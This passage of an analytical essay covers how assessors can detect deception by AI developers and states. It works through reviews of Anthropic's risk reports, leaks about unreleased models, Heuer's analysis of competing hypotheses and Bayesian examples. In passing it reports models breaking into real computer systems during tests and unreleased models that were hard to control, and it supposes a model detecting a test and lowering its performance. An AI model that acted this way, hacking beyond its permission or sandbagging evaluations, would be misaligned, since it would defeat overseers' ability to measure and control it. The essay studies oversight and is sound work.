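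The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. They wrote that it had redacted nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions. A veto right most damages the credibility of favorable reviews, because readers can't tell how many unfavorable ones the company suppressed. This review was critical and was published anyway, so the veto matters less here.

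Reviewers can also find mistakes that a summary doesn't show. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, which used a small staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate and that, without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. The lack of such reports was useful evidence because the model was on sale and many people would have noticed. It would have been weak evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

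A reviewer's request for evidence can expose an omission before the reviewer has read anything. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting transcripts for METR in August, the company came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search could still be bad at recognizing other kinds of incidents.

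METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the deepest investigation so far, which lasted 11 weeks. METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the main finding, but they can tell which parts they have to take on trust.

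They should also know how uncertain the estimate is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anyone who repeats "twice as fast" without the range makes the same mistake as the people who repeated DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure.

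Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not very independent. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it works in a building that also houses some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges argues that a financial auditor in the same position would probably have to step aside. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team since October, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This addresses concerns about a veto, but not Gyges's concern that Anthropic can withdraw access. METR's published criticisms suggest that it is willing to displease Anthropic, but an assessor should still trust those criticisms more than METR's reassurances.

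Anthropic also volunteered some embarrassing facts in the risk report, for instance that it had once run unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for this, presuming that it hadn't silently left out anything worse, but an assessor can't presume that.

### Interviews and leaks

METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The value of such interviews depends heavily on who picks the names. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 5% of a company's staff know about a serious problem:

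Chance that 15 people picked at random include at least one of them: 1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 54%

If the company picks the interviewees, it can exclude everyone who knows about the activity it is hiding. Random selection can include someone who knows, but that person may still say nothing.

Press interviews are worse evidence. After resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear of AI in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's resignation makes Coxon's sincerity easier to believe, but the fear Coxon described is about where AI is heading, and sincere fear is poor evidence of what any particular model can do. Interviewers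 will learn more about a model's abilities by asking people what they have seen it do.

Leaks can reveal information that the subject would not volunteer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story published in November, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

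Even with two dozen sources, several may have been repeating the same internal briefing, and some may have been familiar with the debate without having used the model. The story contains no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean almost anything. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, which gave them a reason to alarm the public. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the gap, but this is weak evidence because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

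The best support for the leak is a public proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician produced the proof using an unreleased version of Claude. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't tell from it how much the mathematician contributed or whether the model is equally far ahead in biology or cyberattacks.

An unreleased model isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This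 is believable, because preparing a model for customers is expensive and a small improvement may not be worth it. The company's account also doesn't contradict the November leak, since AI can change a lot in three months and the sources may have meant a different model.

An assessor can measure part of the gap in hindsight. If a company announces in November that an unreleased model has solved a certain problem, and in May releases its first public model that can solve it, the company had the ability at least six months before its customers did. Repeating this for several releases would give a typical delay and a rough idea of what the company has now. The method fails for companies that announce nothing, and it needs dates, which Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their joint statement on cryptography.

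### Official statements

An American company must file a document called an S-1 before selling shares to the public, and it can face penalties if the filing is misleading. Even so, a carefully worded S-1 can leave the important question unanswered. A government faces no comparable penalty for a misleading statement about its AI, so its statements need more support from trade records, published models or outside tests.

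Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company's policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation and read only the redacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

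The disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic put off the admission, though it may have preferred to. The threshold is a doubling, and METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so two honest people could read the same data and disagree about whether it was crossed. The filing would also be hard to prove wrong, because it says only that something "may" happen soon. An assessor should ask Anthropic which measurement it used, what the result was on the day it filed, and what result would have led it to report crossing the threshold.

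## Weighing deception against innocent explanations

After testing each channel, an assessor usually has evidence that fits several explanations, only some of which involve deception. The best-known method for choosing between them is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which formalizes Heuer's advice to compare several explanations at once. He developed it in the 1970s and described it in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

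### Honest, mistaken and deceptive explanations

In Heuer's eight-step method, analysts list every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently, and then list the evidence and their own assumptions. They make a table and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, and then try to reject explanations rather than confirm them. The explanation with the least evidence against it is probably the best. Next they ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong or had been manipulated by the subject. Finally, they report how likely every explanation is, including the ones they rejected, and write down which future events would change their minds.

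An assessor who suspects deception should list at least one honest explanation, one mistake and one deception. Suppose a company's new model is excellent at ordinary biology but does badly when outside testers ask about dangerous pathogens. The model may really be weak on that subject. The company may have left a safety filter on the test version by accident. Or it may have trained the model to fail. Heuer let analysts mark the table with pluses and minuses, or with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. With invented probabilities:

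| Explanation | Starting probability | Company says the model is safe | Score jumps when testers reword the questions | Company refuses to show the test version's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is weak | 80% | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A filter is on by mistake | 15% | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The company trained it to fail | 5% | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The company's assurance is equally probable under all three explanations, so it can't help to choose between them. If the score jumps, the assessor multiplies each starting probability by the figure for the jump, and divides by the total:

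The model is weak: 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.080, or 36% of the total

A filter is on by mistake: 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, or 48%

The company trained it to fail: 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, or 16%

The jump roughly triples the probability of both deception and a mistake, and a mistake is still three times as likely. Asking for the settings is the only step here that can distinguish deception from a mistake. If the company refuses, the probability of deception rises to 43%, which still leaves an innocent explanation somewhat more likely. If it agrees, the probability of deception falls to about 5%.

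The list of explanations may also be incomplete. A model might have detected that it was being tested and lowered its performance without its developer's knowledge. An assessor who left out that possibility would wrongly assign its probability to the other explanations.

Heuer thought that analysts too often drop deception from their list of hypotheses because they see no sign of it. A well-planned deception wouldn't leave obvious signs, so he recommended keeping the hypothesis until evidence disproves it, or at least until a systematic search finds nothing. His example was India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon, but they would have seen little if India was concealing its preparations. He therefore told analysts to check what they could expect to see before writing "there is no evidence that".

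### Stech and Elsaesser's version

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, warned that the standard method could make analysts easier to deceive. An analyst who asks how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence may forget to ask how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this by faking something that usually accompanies a weapons program but also has other causes.

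They gave the example of krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country, which they described as a by-product of uranium enrichment. (The telltale form of krypton actually comes from reprocessing used reactor fuel, but the reasoning is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 10% chance of having a secret nuclear program, and that 90% of countries with such a program would release detectable krypton:

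If 1% of countries without a program would also release it: 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and 10% becomes 91%

If 50% would, because pipelines are common: 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, and 10% becomes 17%

A government with no program might even release the gas deliberately to frighten its neighbors, which would weaken the evidence further.

Stech and Elsässer blamed failures to detect deception on four errors, and matched each with a remedy. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

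| Error | Example in AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an anomaly or dismissing it | An assessor overlooks a sudden gap in a company's publications | Whaley's methods for finding incongruities |
| Blaming an anomaly on bad data | An assessor assumes that a missing test score is a clerical error | Jones's advice to check it through several channels, in more and less detail |
| Noticing an anomaly but not linking it to a deception tactic | An assessor sees a flood of similar models and doesn't consider dazzling | The analysis of competing hypotheses, with deception on the list |
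| Suspecting a tactic without testing the whole theory | An assessor suspects a hidden model but never asks what the company would gain | A model of how people detect fraud, by Johnson and colleagues |

They then adapted Heuer's method to correct the third error. For a strategic question, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons program, their process runs as follows:

1. Analysts write down hypotheses that can't be true together, including hypotheses of denial and deception. The software adds "Other", so that the list covers every possibility.
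2. They list the available evidence.
3. For each item and each hypothesis, they estimate how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. This step takes the most time, and many items turn out to be uninformative.
4. The software connects the hypotheses, the events they would cause and the evidence of those events in a Bayesian network.
5. The software divides each pair of probabilities to get a likelihood ratio, and lists the observations that would change the result most.

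A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. When an analyst enters an observation, the software recalculates the probability of everything connected to it. For example, a secret cluster would make it more likely that a state had bought extra chips, and the purchase could cause both a gap in the manufacturer's records and a rumor among suppliers. If the analyst already knows about the purchase, the rumor is no further evidence of a cluster. In a simple table, the gap and the rumor could look like two separate signs of one.

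The list from the last step shows an assessor what to look for, but a deceiver who can work out the same list will know what to hide or fake. The list often includes items whose absence would be informative. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that Bayesian networks performed better when they included such absences, known as negative evidence.

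Stech and Elsässer also wanted analysts to separate a fault in one channel, which they called local, from a deception coordinated across many, which they called global. An analyst can't tell which it is from one report, because a satellite photograph obscured by fog looks like one obscured by smoke, and a greedy agent who invents a story may sound like a double agent. Over time, a coordinated deception should keep supporting the same story, while unrelated faults are unlikely to form a pattern. For example, a developer might accidentally give one tester a weaker version of a model than it promised. An accident is harder to believe if this happens to testers in four countries, although one error in the developer's release system could still explain it.

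### The Battle of Midway

Stech and Elsässer illustrated their process with Japan's defeat in June 1942 at Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. Japan planned to invade the island and sink the American aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. But American codebreakers had reconstructed more than 90% of the plan. The US Navy placed its carriers near Midway in advance, sent false radio traffic to suggest they were in the South Pacific, and sank four Japanese carriers.

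The Japanese had considered an ambush in their war games, but they never weighed all the evidence against all the possibilities at once. In May, Japanese aircraft saw two American carriers in the South Pacific, then lost sight of them. American forces destroyed every long-range reconnaissance flight to Midway, and the island's own patrols began to fly 700 miles out instead of 500. Stech and Elsässer entered such evidence into a Bayesian network and calculated how Japanese estimates might have changed:

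| What the Americans would do | Starting estimate | April | May | June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond only after the invasion | 70% | 69% | 29% | Under 2% |
| Not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Wait in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Something else | 1% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Counting the evidence for and against each possibility was much less decisive. Of 18 items, nine favored an ambush and seven opposed it. Eight favored the response Japan expected and nine opposed it. The network produced a clearer answer because it gave some items far more weight than others.

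Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities about 60 years later, when they knew the outcome, so the 98% doesn't show that Japanese analysts could have been that confident at the time. Their 18 items also include a scout plane's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, a day after the June 3 estimate stops.

A network can also produce too much confidence if its links don't reflect what the evidence has in common. To raise an ambush from 9% to 98%, the evidence must be about 500 times as probable with an ambush as without one. Nine independent items could do this even if each had a likelihood ratio of only 2. But suppose the nine items really came from three sources, so that they were worth only three independent items:

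Nine independent items: 2^9 = 512, and 9% becomes 98%

Three independent items: 2^3 = 8, and 9% becomes 44%

The Americans used a more direct test to check their suspicion that "AF", the target in Japanese messages, was Midway. The island's defenders radioed in plain language that they were short of water, and Japanese messages soon reported that AF was short of water. Jones had recommended experiments like this, which lead an adversary to reveal something. Stech and Elsässer suggested that Japan could have tried one too, by pretending to attack toward New Guinea or Australia. If no American carriers had responded, the radio traffic would have looked suspicious.

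Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, raised another problem with Heuer's original method. It tells analysts to discard evidence that barely separates the hypotheses, and so leaves them more dependent on strong indicators, which a deceiver has most reason to fake or suppress. Several weak items can outweigh one strong one. Suppose a single leaked document makes deception six times as likely, in terms of odds, but five independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 0.7:

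6 × 0.7^5 ≈ 1.0

Together, the five observations completely offset the document as evidence, yet an analyst might have discarded all of them as too weak to matter. Pope and his colleagues also objected to Heuer's preference for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. When evidence is uncertain and sources may be lying, the true hypothesis can have the most evidence against it.

### Denials and fruitless searches

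Like a developer's reassuring statement, anything a subject would say or do whether or not it was deceiving has a likelihood ratio near 1:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if deceiving) ÷ P(evidence if not deceiving) ≈ 1

Official denials are usually weak evidence, but a missing denial may be more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of states without a secret cluster would deny having one when asked, as would 95% of states with one. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, so it barely changes the odds that a state has a secret cluster. Silence has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 5, so it multiplies those odds by five.

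The calculation for the inspections of Iraq works for any search that finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability of a secret program before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find the program if it existed. There are two ways to find nothing. The program exists and the search misses it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no program, with probability 1 − *p*. The new probability is the first divided by the sum of both:

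New probability = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

For a starting probability of 10%:

| Chance that the search would find the program | Probability after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the search never mistakes something innocent for the program. It also expresses numerically Heuer's advice about the phrase "there is no evidence that". If an assessor uses the phrase without estimating *d*, readers can't tell how close the search came to settling the question.

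### A hidden cluster

Suppose a state says it has declared all its large AI computing clusters, and an assessor believes there is a 10% chance it is hiding one. The assessor then receives four pieces of evidence. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if there is a hidden cluster | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hidden cluster afterward |
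|---|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite search finds no suspicious site | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 5.4% |
| The government denies having one | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Records don't account for all the state's chips | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.8% |
| An engineer reports having worked there | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 63% |

The satellite result is slightly weaker than the formula implies (5.4% instead of 5.3%) because 2% of searches would turn up a suspicious building even if there were no cluster. The gap in the records counts for little because such gaps are common. The whole calculation takes one line if the assessor works in odds:

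(1 ÷ 9) × 0.51 × 1 × 1.5 × 20 ≈ 1.7, which is a probability of 63%

The engineer's report therefore does nearly all the work. But a rival government might have planted it, perhaps to provoke sanctions. If there were a 4% chance of that, on top of the 1% chance of a false report for some other reason, the probability of receiving the report without a cluster would be 0.05:

Likelihood ratio: 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4

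Chance of a hidden cluster: 25% instead of 63%

This is slightly too low, because the rival might plant a report even if the cluster existed. Allowing for that raises the result to about 28%.

The assessor can find out which assumptions matter most by changing one at a time and leaving the others at their original values:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 63% |
| The starting probability is 5% | 45% |
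| The starting probability is 20% | 79% |
| The satellite search would find 90% of hidden clusters, not 50% | 25% |
| The gap in the records is equally likely either way | 53% |
| The chance of a false report is 5%, not 1% | 25% |
| The chance of a false report is 0.1% | 94% |

The chance of a false report is the most troublesome figure. If it is higher than about 1.7%, the state is more likely than not to be telling the truth, and few people could say from experience whether 1% or 3% is right. The quality of the satellite search affects the result as much, but the assessor can test it by running the same search on known sites.

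A second satellite search would probably help less than the first. Suppose the original 10% consisted of a 4% chance of a large cluster, which the search had a 95% chance of finding, and a 6% chance of a small one, which it had a 20% chance of finding. Together these give the 50% detection rate in the example. If the search finds nothing, any cluster that does exist is 96% likely to be small, and another search of the same kind would have only about a 23% chance of finding it.

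Checking the engineer's story would be more useful. The assessor could look for proof that the engineer worked for the state, or find a colleague who can describe the site independently. An address would be less convincing than it seems, because a competent forger would choose a real building with suitable cooling equipment. It would be better to ask for something that a forger couldn't arrange, such as the week when a crane will replace equipment on the roof, and then buy satellite images from that week. Suppose a genuine engineer would get this right 60% of the time, and a source with no cluster to describe only 2% of the time. Starting from the more cautious 25%:

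If the prediction is right: 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30, and 25% becomes 91%

If it is wrong: 0.40 ÷ 0.98 = 0.41, and 25% becomes 12%

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. A rival that had read about the missing chips might invent an engineer to explain them, and then the report would add less than the calculation suggests.

### Experiments on the method

The most thorough test on working analysts is by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly divided 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization into two groups. One group received half a day of training in the method and instructions to use it, while the other could work however it liked. Most were fairly new to the job, averaging 14 months' experience.

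Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, such as his age and the languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The best answer was Conda, with a probability of 46%.

| | Trained group | Untrained group |
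|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on its assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

The last figure for the untrained group covers only the 16 analysts whose working was clear enough to check. Random guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time, so neither group did well.

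The training improved some of the habits it was supposed to improve, but the analysts didn't turn them into better answers. One reason may be that Heuer's method gives no instructions for using starting probabilities. Dividing each tribe's correct probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the 12 facts alone supported it:

Conda: 46 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.5

Acanda: 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

The facts fit both tribes about equally well, but there were six times as many Conda. An analyst who ignored the tribes' population sizes had no good way to choose between them. An assessor would make the same mistake by treating deception and clerical error as equally likely from the start because both would explain a missing test score.

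The trial was small, and its results are compatible with the training having raised or lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, so it can't rule out a useful benefit. The two groups' methods also differed less than their training would suggest, because 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew their own table, and only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of half a day of training than about the effect of following the method exactly.

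Other experiments have been mostly discouraging too. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases. The informants varied in reliability, and some evidence was described in vague words such as "likely", as it often is in real intelligence work. People who used the method were no better than the rest at giving mutually consistent probabilities. They also tended to treat uninformative evidence as favoring one side. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy directly. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated facts as independent, the error that would be most dangerous in the cluster example.

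The method's main purpose is to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. A small experiment at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, gave some evidence that it does. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) set out to use a more realistic task than the usual abstract puzzles. In the version published in 2008, with 24 participants, the method reduced the bias among people with no analysis experience but not among those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with.

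The layout of the table may also matter. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested 161 staff and students at a British university. Putting the hypotheses down the side reduced confirmation bias, but Heuer's layout, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, did not. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no such bias, which suggests that Heuer's method may address a problem many analysts don't have.

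Defenders of the method can point to a more favorable experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who compared the method with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage. Heuer argued that it improves the odds of reaching the right answer, though he never promised that it would, and that it leaves a record, so colleagues who disagree can find the exact judgment on which they differ. In a 2009 talk quoted by Sources and Methods (2010), a blog about intelligence analysis, he complained that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the most important American estimates, wasn't always using structured techniques and said it should.

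The record helps an international assessor, whose critics will want to see the reasoning. But it is useful only if it shows how the assessor actually reached the conclusion, and nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables.

Defenders can also say that the experiments were too tidy, because real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and work with incomplete evidence and no exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues replied that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. Their reply is persuasive about combining evidence, which the tribe problem tested well, but less so about remembering to consider deception. The experiment supplied all four hypotheses and told the analysts that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so nobody had to ask whether he was lying. Stech and Elsässer wrote in 2004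 that they were running experiments on detecting deception, but their paper reports no results.

An assessor can therefore keep Heuer's list of explanations, which takes little effort, and assign probabilities to them instead of counting the evidence against each one. Some evidence suggests that people can learn to do this. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, intelligence analysts worked through eight problems, giving probabilities for two alternatives in each and then choosing one. Only 53% always chose the alternative they had rated more probable, but after brief training in Bayesian reasoning 83% did. The experiment tested whether the analysts' choices were consistent with their probabilities, not whether they were accurate.

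Bias may also depend on who does the analysis. Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008), in *The CACHE study*, found less bias when people worked alone or in groups with mixed views than in groups whose members already agreed. The study had only nine groups of three students, all using a version of Heuer's method. Still, a panel could easily ask members who disagree about a state or company to write down their probabilities separately before they meet.

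## Avoiding false accusations and reporting a suspicion

An assessor who throws out evidence they should have kept can reach the wrong answer even if they weigh the rest correctly. Heuer thought that suspicion of deception often leads analysts to make this mistake.

### Why alertness can backfire

Heuer accepted that alertness to deception helps up to a point, because analysts who have never considered it may then notice something they had overlooked. Beyond that point, more alertness mostly makes analysts rely on what they already believed. Heuer compared them to a magician's audience, whose alertness helps the magician control where they look.

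Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has caught up with the leaders. Three independent reports say that it has, and one says that it hasn't. At full strength, each report makes its own conclusion three times as likely, in terms of odds. If the assessor doubts a report, that figure falls to 1.2:

| How the assessor treats the reports | Odds that the laboratory has caught up | Probability |
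|---|---|---|
| Takes all four at full strength | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Doubts all four equally | 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ÷ 1.2 = 0.36 | 26% |
| Doubts only the three surprising ones | 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.14 | 13% |

In the last row, the assessor ends up more confident that the laboratory is behind, although three of the four reports indicated the opposite. Heuer expected this result when a deceiver exploits a preconception. A laboratory that wanted to look weak would have planted the one reassuring report, the only one the assessor still trusts.

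Whaley's ten leaked war plans suggest that this happens in practice, since the recipients believed all five fakes and only one of the five genuine plans. Taken literally, a recipient's belief in a plan was evidence that it was fake, with a likelihood ratio of 5. The true ratio is probably less extreme. Whaley mostly studied successful surprises, and an army that believed a genuine plan would usually have prepared for the attack, so such cases were less likely to reach his list. Heuer suspected a gap in the other direction too, because historians seldom study cases in which someone wrongly suspected deception. That mistake may therefore be common but unnoticed.

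People also find deception an appealing explanation. It turns confusing facts into a tidy story in which someone planned everything, when in fact an official may have blundered or two departments may not have talked to each other. Successful deceptions are also easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody deceived anyone. Heuer added that intelligence officers often take the discovery of a deception as a sign of penetrating analysis, so whoever suggests one has something to gain.

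Another bias is the tendency to attribute other people's actions to their character and one's own to circumstances. Heuer learned from talking to CIA analysts that specialists on the Soviet Union explained Chinese actions by the nature of the Chinese and Soviet actions by the pressures on Moscow, while China specialists did the reverse. An American assessor could easily treat an American laboratory's silence as commercial caution and a Chinese laboratory's silence as concealment. A panel can check for this by asking what it would conclude if the other country's company had done the same thing.

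The case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, shows how long analysts can go on believing in a deception once they have assumed it. The CIA confined him for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine. Bruce writes that suspicions about him lasted a decade and rested on a theory of a Soviet "master plot". James Angleton, the chief of counterintelligence, overestimated how pervasive Soviet deception was. After Angleton's forced retirement, senior operations officers resisted any claim of strategic deception, so the false alarm also made the agency less willing to look for real deception.

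Israeli intelligence's mistake about Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem did much less harm, because the government received him anyway.

### What a false alarm could cost

If an international panel wrongly announced that a state had a secret model for attacking power grids, rival governments might start a crash program to match it and shorten safety testing to save a few months. The accused state, seeing its rivals speed up, could decide to build the model it had never had. The supposed missile gap similarly led to a real American build-up, but missiles can sit unused in silos, while governments racing to catch up in AI might deploy poorly tested models at once.

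A false accusation against a company would be less dangerous but could reduce what outsiders learn. A developer that voluntarily published an embarrassing incident and was then accused of hiding something worse would probably publish less next time. The panel would also lose credibility. Heuer described how a deceiver could exploit this by provoking several false alerts so that the victim ignored the real one. A state could plant rumors of a secret cluster, let outsiders find an ordinary warehouse, and repeat the trick until nobody investigated.

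False alarms can easily outnumber correct accusations when most subjects are honest. Suppose a panel reviews 40 claims, of which 4 are deceptive. It flags 75% of the deceptive claims and 20% of the honest ones:

Correct accusations: 4 × 0.75 = 3

False accusations: 36 × 0.20 ≈ 7

Seven of its ten accusations would be wrong. A stricter panel that flagged 50% of the deceptive claims and 2% of the honest ones would make two correct accusations and, on average, 0.7 false ones, but it would miss two deceptions instead of one.

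How strict to be depends on what the panel intends to do. Let *p* be the probability of deception, *F* the cost of acting on a false suspicion, and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. If acting would prevent the whole loss, the panel should act when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that missing the deception would cost 10 units, a needless private question 1, and a false public accusation 30:

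Private question: 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

Public accusation: 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%

A private question alone won't prevent all the harm, so the threshold for asking one should be somewhat higher. If asking prevented half the harm, the threshold would be 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 17%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows why a suspicion can be strong enough to justify asking and far too weak to publish. If missing a deception would be catastrophic, the panel should act on weaker suspicions without waiting for good evidence, but it should look first for actions that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

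### Five safeguards

Suppose a company tells a regulator in May that none of its models can find serious software flaws without expert help. By July, its security staff have reported 40 such flaws in widely used programs, up from three in all of the previous year.

The assessor should first write down a deception hypothesis that says who is hiding what, how and why. An example is "By May the company was using an unreleased model that finds serious flaws on its own, and it denied this to avoid restrictions." A claim like "The company isn't being open about its models" is too vague to test. The innocent explanations should be equally specific, such as that the company hired more security researchers, paid a contractor, or gave its experts better tools for working with a model that everyone already knew about.

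Before collecting more evidence, the assessor should also write down what would refute the hypothesis. Dated work records showing that people had found most of the flaws would count heavily against it. So would an experiment in which experts using the released model found most of the same flaws, provided that the model's training data didn't describe them. An honest company must be able to pass the test. No company can prove that it has no secret model anywhere on its servers, just as Iraq couldn't prove that it had no hidden weapons. A hypothesis isn't ready to use if the assessor can't think of any result that would count against it.

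Next, the assessor should ask the company for an explanation. The question will warn a dishonest company, so the assessor should first save copies of the company's statements, the flaw reports and any test results. Asking how the staff found the 40 flaws is better than asking whether the company has a secret model, because it calls for details that outsiders can check and reveals less of the assessor's suspicion. Setting a deadline also helps. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another member's request for clarification.

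If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, two teams should receive the same evidence. One argues for deception, the other argues for the strongest innocent explanation, and someone from neither team decides. Heuer recommended a devil's advocate to argue for deception, but by this stage the innocent explanation is more likely to lack a defender. This arrangement may fail if people argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold. Agreement between the teams also isn't independent confirmation, because they used the same evidence.

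Finally, the assessor should set a date for review. Without a deadline, a suspicion can last for years without new evidence, and people come to treat it as established. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for a full assessment of the open questions about Iran by March 2025, or by spring at the latest. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), dated May 31, was the response.

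Heuer pointed out that people adjust too little from an earlier estimate, even when warned about it. He suggested rethinking the problem from scratch, though he knew of no experiment showing that this works. An easy way to try it is to give the evidence to someone who hasn't seen the earlier estimate.

### Where the work should sit

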